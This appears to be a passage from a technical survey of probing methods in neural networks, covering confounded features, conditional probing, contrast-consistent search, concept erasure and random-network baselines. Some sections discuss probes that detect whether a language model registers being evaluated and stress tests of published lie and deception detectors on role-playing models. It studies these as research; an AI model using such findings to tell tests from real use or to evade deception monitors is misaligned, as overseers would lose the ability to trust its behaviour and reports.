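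Devbunova filled the missing cells by having another language model rewrite users' requests as benchmark questions and by using the opening lines of dialogues from a conversational test as casual evaluation prompts. The table gives the share of prompts that linear probes on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B classified as evaluation.

| Probe's training data | Tests, benchmark format | Tests, casual format | Requests, casual format | Requests, benchmark format |
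|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark-format tests and casual requests | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four cells | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The usual probe's classifications matched the format of the requests almost perfectly. But when the rewriting only made the tone academic, the probe classified almost none of the requests as evaluation.

Building the missing cells can introduce new differences. The rewriting model accidentally filled in answers to some of the requests. With these answers present, the usual probe classified only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation, so the answers had hidden part of the effect. Length could also have explained the results, since the benchmark questions had a median of 248 characters and the requests 113. Devbunova therefore selected requests that matched the questions in length.

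The second row of the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because the retrained probe could have learned to recognise where the requests came from. All the requests, in both formats, came from one collection of chats, and none of the tests did. Devbunova also tried both probes on 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, and they classified every prompt as ordinary use. This suggests that the retrained probe had probably not learned a general concept of being tested.

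Testing a probe on sources or combinations it never saw in training is stricter than balancing alone. An experimenter can train the probe on three of the four cells and test it on the last, or leave out an entire source. Bernardi and colleagues' tests on new conditions follow the same logic. A failure is harder to interpret than a success, because the representation may hold the target in a different format in each context. A success still doesn't rule out a third feature that is correlated with the target in every cell.

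Crossing also becomes impractical as the number of rivals grows. Ten yes-or-no rivals and a yes-or-no target make 2^11 = 2,048 cells, more than the number of photographs in the boat example. Balancing the target against each rival separately needs far fewer inputs but doesn't rule out combinations of rivals. For example, if the target is the XOR of two rivals, it can be balanced against each of them even though the two together determine it.

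Finally, an experimenter can cross the target feature only with rival features that someone has thought of. Vafa and colleagues could compare Othello boards that allow the same next moves because they already suspected that the networks tracked legal moves.

### What the representation adds to the rival

Sometimes an experimenter can measure a rival but can't collect enough conflict cases. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed giving the rival to the probe. One probe receives the rival B together with the representation φ(X), and another receives B with zeros in place of the representation. The difference in performance is what the representation adds:

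Perf([B; φ(X)]) − Perf([B; 0])

A common alternative is to train one probe on the representation and another on the rival, then subtract the rival's score from the representation's. The difference can be negative even when the representation is useful. Suppose a representation shows whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence, and does the same for other ambiguous words, but contains nothing about unambiguous ones. It predicts parts of speech worse than a fixed vector for each word does, because most words are unambiguous. Conditional probing doesn't penalise the representation for lacking information already available from the word.

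If log loss measures performance, the difference estimates the usable information that the representation adds to B. Accuracy can stay the same even when the representation adds information. In the boat example, knowing whether there is water leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the boat, and adding the noisy sign lowers this to 0.364. The sign therefore adds 0.105 bits, but accuracy is 90% with or without it.

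Hewitt and colleagues used conditional probing to revisit the comparison of ELMo's layers, which selectivity had left unclear. With each word's fixed vector as the baseline, subtracting the baseline's score from each layer's gave 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the gap arose because the second layer had lost information that the fixed vectors already supply. In RoBERTa, a twelve-layer transformer, conditional probing also showed context-dependent part-of-speech information lasting into deeper layers than subtraction had suggested. Conditioning made no difference for named entities or sentiment.

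A positive result still depends on what the probe can compute from the rival feature, B. If B consists of two fair coin flips and the task is to predict their XOR, a linear probe gets no information about the answer from B. Adding a representation that contains the XOR then gives the probe a full bit, even though B already determines the answer. Encoding B in a form that the probe can use more easily, or using a more powerful probe, reduces this problem.

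Conditioning cannot help when the rival feature always coincides with the target. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave 250 questions from each of three benchmarks to the language model Qwen3-14B. One benchmark tested deduction, one induction and one abduction (choosing the best explanation). A linear probe on the model's activations identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. They then predicted the activations from the source of the question, the number of answer options and the length of the response, and subtracted the prediction. The probe's accuracy fell to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

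The conclusion that format explains the entire separation may be true, but the result would have been almost the same if the network had represented only the type of reasoning. Each type came from a single source, so subtracting each source's average also subtracts each type's average, and a linear probe can then do little better than guess. Distinguishing the two explanations would require questions of different types from the same source.

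### Varying the wording

The wording of a prompt can also be a rival explanation, and it is easy to overlook because most experiments use only one wording. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) measures how wording affects a common method for studying evaluation awareness. Researchers average a network's activations over prompts that announce an evaluation, and again over prompts that describe ordinary use. The difference between the two averages is a direction in activation space. They then measure how well this direction separates other examples of tests and requests, and compare the scores of different models.

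Noël wrote six announcements of an evaluation and six descriptions of ordinary use, and placed all 36 pairings around identical task texts. The score was the largest distance of the AUROC from 0.5 at any layer, measured on 400 separate examples. Across four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the correlation between this score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94. It was positive for 21 pairings and negative for 15. With the same announcement, changing the description of ordinary use moved the correlation from −0.82 to +0.94. Two earlier studies had found opposite trends with model size, and both results lie within this range.

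The directions also depended on the wording of the prompts. Two directions built from the same prompts but different task texts had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means identical. Directions built from different prompts had an average similarity of 0.375, corresponding to an angle of about 68 degrees.

A correlation over four models could easily be noise. Noël split the scoring examples in half, and the trends for the 36 combinations correlated at 0.78 between the halves. The choice of examples is therefore not the main cause of the differences, but both halves use the same four models, so another four might show different trends. Two more series of models, with six and four sizes, also gave both positive and negative correlations.

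To find out how many prompts a fair comparison needs, Noël estimated how much of the variation in scores came from each source. If V stands for variance, the reliability of a comparison between models is

V_model / (V_model + V_model×prompt/k + V_model×example/n + V_rest/(kn))

where k is the number of prompt combinations and n the number of blocks of scoring examples. The term V_model×prompt is large when different prompts put the models in different orders, and it was 13.4 times V_model×example. With one combination and one block, reliability was 0.018 out of 1. Unlimited examples would raise it only to 0.021, but unlimited prompts would raise it to 0.541. About nine combinations would be enough for the conventional standard of 0.80 if the models really differ as much as published scores suggest.

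In the scoring examples, the tests were synthetic multiple-choice questions and the requests came from real users, so a classifier that only counted words separated them with an AUROC of 0.993. Noël also randomly swapped the two sides of each contrast to build directions with no information about evaluation. On average, these directions reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores for the same models. A high score on these examples is therefore weak evidence that a network represents that it is being tested.

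Varying the wording can't remove features that all the wordings share. About 27% of the variance in Noël's directions was common to all 36 combinations. That part might reflect the idea of evaluation, or only vocabulary that the six announcements share.

### Truth when nobody has the answers

Anyone can check whether a photograph shows a boat, but some researchers want to use probes to find out whether a language model represents a statement as true even when no person can check it. Without the correct answers, the experimenter can't sort the statements by whether they are true, or notice that the probe is detecting a correlated feature instead of truth.

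One proposed solution, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses no answers. It turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No", and looks for a probe whose outputs p⁺ and p⁻ for the two texts behave like probabilities of truth. They should add up to 1, and one of them should be close to 0. The loss for each question is

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that this condition does not single out truth. For any feature h that gives each question a 0 or a 1, setting p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h makes both terms zero, so a probe for h scores as well as a probe for truth. Which feature the method finds depends on which is easiest to find in the activations.

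Farquhar and colleagues tested CCS and other methods that don't use labels by adding competing features to prompts about film reviews. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of the prompts, the methods were 50% accurate on whether the review was positive, and several had detected the added word instead. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the methods predicted her opinion. A probe trained with correct labels still worked well, so the representation contained the information about the review. Even in this experiment, the competing feature was hard to identify. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the methods may have detected only whether the word for Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt.

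Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built more realistic tests and compared many more methods in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. Some methods prompt the model directly, either with no examples or with examples it has labelled itself over several rounds (bootstrapping). Others search the activations without labels, using CCS or principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction of greatest variation. An "easy-to-hard" probe learns from labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that it will also work on harder questions.

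Canavan and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on choosing between a correct and an incorrect solution to a school maths problem, adding a feature to one of the two solutions at random. When the prompt mentioned that a professor agreed with that solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the feature was extra punctuation, and within 2 points when it was a change of tense.

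Other tests used a competing feature that was already in the data. One dataset contains political statements from a fact-checking website, with uncorrelated labels for factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's answers matched the leaning labels better than the correctness labels. Nearly every method's answers still matched the leaning labels better when the prompt asked about correctness. The only exceptions were methods that combined many PCA directions. Online comments gave a similar result. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, the answers from every method except bootstrapping matched the toxicity labels about as well as, or better than, the explicitness labels.

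Canavan and colleagues suggest that the methods follow whichever feature is most salient (prominent) to the model. This fits the results, but they infer salience from the same scores it is supposed to explain. An independent measure, such as how much of the variation in the activations each feature accounts for, would make the explanation easier to test. The model may also lack information about whether many of the political statements are correct. The tests favored the methods in one respect, because Canavan and colleagues used the correct labels to decide which end of an unsupervised direction meant "true".

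### Unbalanced and unanswerable questions

Canavan and colleagues tested two other challenges. One is a training set in which nearly all the answers are the same, as when almost every computer command that a company records is safe. CCS and PCA probes first subtract the average activations of the texts ending in "Yes" from the activations of each of those texts, and do the same for "No", to remove the effect of the final word. But if every claim in the training set is correct, every "Yes" is true and every "No" is false, so the subtraction may remove information about truth too. Consistent with this, both kinds of probe did much worse on maths problems when all the training solutions were correct. Surprisingly, they did about as well as usual, or better, when all the solutions were incorrect.

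On sequences of computer commands, when at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no method that used those examples had an AUROC above 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe, which doesn't use them, reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter model.

The remaining challenge is questions with no correct answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give the maths solutions very high or very low scores and the value judgements intermediate ones. They measured the share of the total variance in scores that came from differences among the maths scores. This share is 50% if the two groups have identical scores, and approaches 100% if the value judgements cluster in the middle. Every method that had no labels for these questions stayed below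 60%, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths. The test is itself confounded, because maths and politics are easy to tell apart, and CCS partly sorted the examples by their source.

Canavan and colleagues tried two improvements. They trained a probe on CCS and the easy labelled questions together, hoping the easy questions would steer it away from irrelevant features. They also combined 128 or 256 directions, weighting them by their agreement with each other or by their accuracy on the easy questions. Both methods helped in some cases, such as the PCA combinations on the political statements, but neither worked reliably across the three challenges.

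### Lie detectors and role-play

Correlated features can also mislead probes trained with correct labels. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight published probes for truth, lies or deception on language models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, which gave half of them as the ordinary assistant and half while playing one of 15 characters. They counted an answer as false if it contradicted what the assistant normally says, even if it fit the character's beliefs.

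Most of the probes separated the two kinds of answer well, but each false answer followed a prompt that introduced a character and each true answer followed the ordinary prompt. A probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore placed both answers after the character's prompt. They also built three tests in which the true answer always conflicts with a rival:

- **Likelihood:** the preceding conversation rewards false answers, so the model expects another one.
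- **Character's belief:** the prompt describes someone who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13, but does not require the model to agree.
- **Compliance:** the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets, and only the false answer has them.

The table gives the AUROC of five probes on Llama 3.3 70B. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and a value near 0 means the probe usually ranks false answers above true ones.

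| Probe's training data | Separate prompts | Character's prompt for both | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
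| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On the compliance test, all but one of the published probes scored below 0.4, so they apparently treated obedience as a sign of truth. The exception, which isn't in the table, compares the model's activations for "Yes" and "No" after the question "Are you being deceptive?" It scored 0.956 on compliance but only 0.196 with separate prompts, so it may have succeeded on compliance for the wrong reason, like the probe that outputs "boat" when there is no water.

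Von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe on much the same true and false statements as the probe in the first row, plus questions with a misleading instruction. For example, the instruction is to answer "No" to every question, and the question is whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both answers and label "Yes" as true. Adding such questions raised the score on the compliance test from 0.105 to 1.000. Von Klinski and colleagues note that this is not very surprising, because they designed the training data to separate truth from compliance and likelihood.

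The role-play results are better evidence because the probe's training included no characters. Von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the character's prompt and also after the ordinary assistant's prompt, where the true answer is usually the more compliant one. The new probe scored 0.976 after the character's prompt and 0.978 after the assistant's. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.328 and 0.991, so its success depended on the prompt.

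On Google's Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on the tests for three rival features: likelihood, the character's belief and compliance. But it failed the role-play test, scoring only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues think it probably tracks another feature, which they have not identified.

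## Whether the network uses what a probe finds

A probe may detect exactly the intended feature even though the network's later layers ignore it. To test whether a network uses a feature, researchers mainly either train networks on data where the feature can't help, or erase the feature inside a trained network and check whether the output changes.

### Information with no use

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one training set every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the judgement. A probe on an encoder trained on this set could still tell past from present tense in other sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for an encoder trained on equally many sentences of mixed tense. Results were similar for probes that tested whether the subject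 or the object was singular or plural.

Much of this information came from the word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. When the encoders started training with random word vectors instead, the two accuracies fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above the 50% expected from guessing.

For a cleaner test, Ravichander and colleagues replaced the sentences with strings of the letters *a* and *b*. The network received two strings and had to output whether they began with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter *c* into some strings, somewhere after the first letter, and trained a probe to detect it. The four training sets differed only in which strings contained *c*.

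| Training set | Strings that contain *c* | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | A random half | 90.3% |
| Uncorrelated with the answer | First strings that begin with *a* | 93.6% |
| Partly useful | All strings that begin with *a* | 91.1% |
| Fully useful | Both strings, whenever the answer is yes | 100% |

The network solved its own task perfectly in all four cases. The probe would have scored 50.2% by always giving the most common answer. The middle two sets are less clear-cut than their names suggest, because a *c* in the first string reveals that the string begins with *a*, so the network could have used *c* instead of the first letter. But in the noise set *c* is useless for the task, and the probe still scored 90.3% at detecting it. A probe score of about 90% therefore gives almost no indication of whether the network needs the information.

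Spare capacity may be part of the reason. Networks with smaller representations solved the task equally well but retained less information about *c*.

Ravichander and colleagues also tried to make the network discard *c* by training it against a classifier for detecting the letter. In the noise set, that classifier's accuracy ended at 47.8%, no better than guessing, but a newly trained probe detected *c* with 95.3% accuracy, so the network still encoded the letter even though the first classifier could not detect it.

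### Erasing a property

Those experiments required new networks. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed a test for a network that already exists:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the representation.
2. Erase the direction that the probe reads. If w is that direction, with length 1, replace each representation h with h − (h·w)w. A property with many possible values has several such directions, and the experimenter erases them all.
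3. Train a new probe on the edited representations, erase its directions too, and repeat until a new probe barely beats always giving the most common answer.
4. Run the rest of the network on the edited representations and measure how much its output changes.
5. Repeat step 4 after erasing the same number of random directions, since any damage to the representation may affect the output.

They applied this test to the representation from which BERT predicts words. The input included the word BERT had to predict, and BERT's accuracy before any erasure was 94%.

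| Property | Most common answer | Probe accuracy | Directions erased | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4% | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 13.2% | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, broad | 31.8% | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 86.1% | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
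| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 58.5% | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A linear probe could find phrase boundaries fairly well, but erasing the information about them did not reduce BERT's accuracy. Elazar and colleagues suggest that an earlier part of the network may have used this information. When they hid the word that BERT had to predict, however, erasing phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and erasing phrase ends lowered it to 56.2%.

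The large drop for grammatical relations is fairly weak evidence that BERT uses them. Erasing them removed 738 of the representation's 768 dimensions, and erasing as many random directions caused nearly as large a drop.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the test for three of the properties. For two of them, erasing random directions did more damage than erasing the chosen ones. The paper then tried two methods that erase far fewer directions. For each possible value of the property, mean projection erases the direction from the average representation of inputs with that value to the average of all the others. LEACE, a related method, provably removes all the information available to a linear probe. Each table cell gives BERT's word accuracy after erasing the property, followed by its accuracy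 after erasing equally many random directions.

| Property | Repeated probes | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% / 4.7% | 79.5% / 94.0% | 86.8% / 93.7% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 14.6% / 4.9% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 71.0% / 94.0% |
| Part of speech, broad | 73.0% / 90.2% | 86.9% / 94.1% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

After erasure with either of the newer methods, a fresh linear probe scored at most 3.5 points above always guessing the most common answer. BERT does seem to use all three properties, but much less than it first appeared to. For example, erasing grammatical relations lowered its accuracy by 7 to 15 points instead of 87.

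*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) compared the leading intervention methods and found that all of them trade completeness (removing the whole property) against selectivity (leaving everything else intact). Methods that changed a property to a different value were more complete and reliable than methods that erased it.

### Refitting the probe

Many experimenters skip step 3 and erase only the direction found by the original probe. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, checked whether this removes the information, using small four-layer networks trained on three tasks:

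- **Parity:** say at each point whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even.
- **Brackets:** say how many brackets are currently open.
- **Permutations:** track the order of three objects through a series of rearrangements.

The 60 networks were of five kinds, including transformers, LSTMs and Mamba, with four training runs for each kind and task. In 58 of them, a probe retrained after the erasure had almost the same accuracy as the original. For brackets, the transformer's probe scored 100% before and after. For parity, the accuracy of Mamba's probe went from 98.7% to 98.8%.

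Erasing one direction reduced the accuracy of some of the bracket networks' own answers by about a third, but reduced accuracy by at most 4.9% in the parity and permutation networks. The information was still there in every case, so these results don't show that the bracket networks need it or that the others don't, which would be the usual interpretation.

Jiang explains this with a representation that stores the answer y, which is either 1 or −1, twice, as h = (y, y). If a probe reads only the first number, erasing that number leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can still read y perfectly. The network fails if its later layers read only the first number, but its answer doesn't change if they read only the second. If they add the two numbers, the total shrinks from 2y to y but keeps its sign, so the answer is still correct. The drop in accuracy therefore depends on which copies the later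 layers read, and doesn't show whether the network needs y.

Jiang then continued until no linear probe could beat guessing, or until 100 of the 128 directions in the layer were gone. The measure of damage is

relative drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance accuracy)

For example, a parity network that falls from 99% to 52% has a relative drop of 47/49, or 0.96. The average relative drop was between 0.78 and 0.98 in nine of the ten combinations of network type with parity or permutations, compared with at most 0.04 for random directions. The networks did need information that had looked unimportant when only one direction was missing.

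However, most of these tests took place at the last layer, where the result is close to guaranteed. Only a normalisation step and the output layer follow it, and the output layer computes weighted sums, as a linear probe does. If no linear probe can recover the answer there, the output layer can hardly recover it either.

The bracket results are more informative because they come from earlier layers. In the transformer's first layer, erasing 32 directions caused a relative drop of 0.83, while erasing 32 random directions caused a drop of 0.04. With 100 directions, the drops were 0.93 and 0.59, so much of the damage came from the number of directions erased.

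The information a probe finds was harder to erase from larger networks. In two language models with 130 and 160 million parameters, further trained on parity, erasing up to 256 directions caused average relative drops of 0.89 and 0.71, with large differences between runs. Across the parity and bracket tasks, a probe's performance fell to chance in only 4 of 16 cases.

The procedure also leaves any information that only a nonlinear probe can read. Jiang considered the complete removal of such information an open problem, but there has been progress since. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) erased gender from representations of short biographies and then tried to recover it with three kinds of nonlinear probe. The probes' accuracy was within 0.6 to 3.1 points of the 53.7% baseline, while accuracy for the person's profession remained at 73% to 75%. On another dataset,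 one probe was still 7 points above the baseline.

### The number of directions

In *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) proved that the number of erasures a network needs can change when someone rewrites its representation in different coordinates. A network that needs 100 erasures therefore hasn't necessarily spread the information over 100 directions.

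In their example, S and N are independent Gaussian variables, and the property is whether S is positive. If the representation is (S, N), the probe reads the first number, and erasing it removes the property in one step. Now suppose that the representation is (S + N, N). It contains exactly the same information, since subtracting the second number from the first gives S. The probe therefore reads the direction (1, −1), and erasing this leaves only the perpendicular direction (1, 1), along which the representation equals

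(S + N) + N = S + 2N

This quantity has a correlation of 1/√5 with S, so a new probe can still predict whether S is positive with about 65% accuracy. The procedure therefore needs a second step, even though the property depends on the single variable S in both cases. Subtracting S from the first number, which leaves (N, N), would have removed the property in one step.

The number of erasures needed also depends on the erasure method. For a property with two values, such as parity, an experimenter can always make linear probes fail by erasing one direction, the difference between the average representations for the two values. Every weighted sum of the representation's coordinates then has the same average for both values, so no linear probe can achieve a lower log loss than a constant guess. Jiang's parity networks needed an average of 66 to 100 erasures because the procedure erased the probes'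 directions instead. The refitting check is still valid, because if a new probe is as accurate as the old one, the information is still there, however many directions hold it.

### Features the probe reads and features the model reads

A probe's direction can also mix features that the network uses with features that it doesn't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, separated the two kinds in a probe for truth on Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google. They instructed the model to give wrong answers to questions about factual statements. They then split its activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a sum of many features, only a few of which are active at once.

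They ranked the features by how closely each matched the probe's direction, and again by how strongly each affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists, though chance would give fewer than one. Erasing 16 shared features changed 13% of the model's answers, and erasing 54 changed 27%. Erasing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and erasing random features changed 1%.

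The comparison favours the shared features, because Tiwari and colleagues chose them partly for their effect on the answer. The gap was also smaller when they ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Erasing the shared features then changed 12.2% of answers, and erasing the probe-only features changed 8.5%. The probe-only features' small effect on the model's answers is more striking, because erasing them shifted the probe's own output about five times as much as erasing the shared ones.

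Models also differ in how strongly the directions a probe finds affect their predictions. In all four models tested, *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found directions that indicate which broader category a term belongs to. But in one of them, Qwen3 14B, changing the representation along these directions often had only a weak effect on predictions.

### Simple features take up more of the representation

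Erasing a feature takes work, so researchers often judge its importance by how much of the representation it accounts for. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) showed in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* that this can be badly misleading. They trained small networks to report two features of a list of 32 binary digits. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. Each feature had its own output, and the networks learned to report both perfectly on new lists.

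The measure of a feature's size is the share of variance it explains. The experimenter predicts the representation from the feature and calculates

R² = 1 − (squared prediction error) / (total squared variation around the mean)

In a follow-up, *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) found that the easy feature explained more than 50% of the variance in the layer just before the output and the hard feature only about 5%, even though the two mattered equally to the output. A small signal can be as useful as a large one because the output layer can multiply it by a larger weight. If a layer stores one feature as 3 or −3 and another as 1 or −1, the first has nine times the variance, but the sign of the second is just as easy to read.

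Lampinen and colleagues confirmed that the network used the signals for both the easy and the hard feature. Pushing the representation along either feature's direction reversed the network's answers about that feature without affecting its answers about the other. The hard feature even needed a smaller push than the easy one.

Part of the bias comes from the order of learning. Networks learn easy features first, and training on the hard feature beforehand narrowed the gap in variance between easy and hard features. A network can also compute a hard feature in several ways, which spreads the feature over different patterns of activity. Training the hard feature first and counting every pattern of its four digits eliminated the gap. Features rare in the training data took up less variance than equally hard but common ones. In transformers, features reported earlier in the output took up more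 variance than later ones.

The bias appeared in simple networks, transformers and image networks, but there were exceptions. In one experiment with images of single objects, a ResNet (a type of image network) represented shape most strongly, although colour was easier to learn. Simple networks trained with dropout and the Adam optimiser slightly favoured the hard feature. An experimenter therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming that it always favours simple features.

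This affects methods that start from the directions of greatest variance. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two principal components of a network's representation, its output for the easy feature was perfect but its output for the hard one was at chance. Doing better than chance on the hard feature took at least four components. Treating all directions equally would not solve the problem because, as they point out, a network with two such outputs needs only two dimensions of its last hidden layer, so most of the others are irrelevant to its behaviour.

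Similarity scores have the same weakness. A network trained on both an easy and a hard feature scored as very similar to one trained only on the easy feature, and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. In some cases, networks that computed the same hard features scored as less similar to each other than to networks that computed only easy ones.

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) shows more generally that networks with two linear layers can have similar representations while computing different functions, or different representations while computing the same function. For an example of the second case, suppose the layers multiply the input x by matrices W₁ and then W₂, so the output is W₂W₁x. Replacing these matrices with AW₁ and W₂A⁻¹, for any invertible matrix A, can change the representation but not the output. The paper also finds that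 networks robust to noise in their weights have much less of this freedom, so comparing their representations may reveal more about the functions they compute.

### What each outcome supports

An erasure test measures the accuracy of a refitted probe and the performance of the network, and each result is hard to interpret without the other.

| Refitted probe | Network's performance | Supported conclusion |
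|---|---|---|
| Still accurate | Unchanged | None about use, because the network may ignore the information or read what remains |
| Still accurate | Falls | The network relied on the erased directions, but may not need the information as such |
| At chance | Unchanged | The network doesn't need the information in any form that this kind of probe can read |
| At chance | Falls more than with random directions | The network needs something in the erased directions, probably the information but possibly something erased with it |

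The phrase boundaries in BERT belong in the third row. They were decodable but unused, at least for predicting visible words from that layer.

The same pattern can also occur when a network uses information that a linear probe can't read. In one of Jiang's Mamba networks, erasing 23 directions reduced a new parity probe's accuracy to 51.4%, but the network still solved the task. It must have used the answer in some other form, perhaps through the nonlinear normalisation step. This is a single training run, so it may not be typical.

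In principle, a network could use information at every step that no practical probe could find. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting them. Such calculations are usually too slow to be practical, so ordinary networks are unlikely to rely on them.

Redundant routes are easier to miss because two standard tests can suggest opposite conclusions about them. Suppose a network adds two signals, A and B, and answers "yes" if the total is positive. If both are −1, the total is −2 and the answer is "no". Erasing A leaves a total of −1 and the same answer, which suggests that A is unimportant. Setting A to 10 gives a total of 9 and reverses the answer, which suggests that A alone controls the output. Neither test reveals B, but the experimenter can find it by erasing A and refitting the probe, then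 erasing both signals together.

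## Testing the suite on networks and data whose contents are known

Refitting a probe or crossing two features checks one finding at a time, but a suite of tasks can also tend to detect too much or too little. To measure this, researchers run the suite on networks that can't have learned the information (negative controls) and on networks or data in which they have planted known information (positive controls).

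### Findings in a random network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration with a BERT that has random weights and so has learned nothing. The paper gave this network 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged each layer's activations over the words of each sentence. It then tested whether the principal components of these averages correlated with sentiment. Several did, with p-values below 0.05, and a simple probe also predicted sentiment better than guessing.

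The correlations are each weak, and correcting for the number of tests would remove them. But the probe's success is probably real, because even an untrained network represents different words differently, and a probe can learn that "terrible" tends to appear in negative reviews. To find out what training added, an experimenter has to compare the trained network with random ones.

The paper turns this comparison into a test. The experimenter creates B networks with the same architecture and random weights, runs the whole analysis on each, and calculates

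p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random networks match or beat the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Adding 1 to both numbers counts the trained network as one of the draws. This guarantees that a network no different from the random ones has at most a 5% chance of getting a p-value of 0.05 or less, however few random networks are used. The paper's claim that full randomisation leaves no false findings of this kind is slightly too strong, since up to 5% can remain.

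The paper applied the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each. On sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks. At the usual 5% threshold, this means at least five of the 100 random networks matched or beat the trained one at each layer. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since its later layers were further ahead of the random networks than its earlier ones. A task such as recognising sarcasm, in which individual words reveal less about the answer, might show a clearer difference.

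On parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better than the random networks. The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a language model with 160 million parameters. The word vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the last layer, and the trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. By the final layers, the trained network was about 25 standard deviations ahead, mostly because the random networks differed so little from each other. The difference in R² is therefore worth publishing too.

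### Choosing what to randomise

In the geography task, the random networks kept the trained word vectors and had random weights only in the later layers, so this baseline measures what those layers add. Randomising all the weights measures the effect of training as a whole, as in the untrained baselines that Vafa and colleagues used for Othello.

Shuffling the labels is a weaker comparison. It measures what a probe scores when the labels are unrelated to the inputs, so the random BERT's success on sentiment would probably be mistaken for a finding. Control tasks also change the labels, but they measure how much a probe can memorise.

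The paper also suggests rotating the representation at random. This comparison is useless for an ordinary linear probe, because rotating the probe's weights in the same way gives the same score. It is better suited to testing claims about individual numbers in the representation, such as the claim that one of them tracks an object's colour.

### Two hundred tests at once

A task family worsens the multiple-testing problem seen in the salmon study, because it produces many tests by design. Suppose a suite has 200 tasks and the trained network has learned nothing relevant to any of them. With a significance threshold of 0.05 for each test, the suite will produce about 10 false findings on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95^200, or more than 99.99%.

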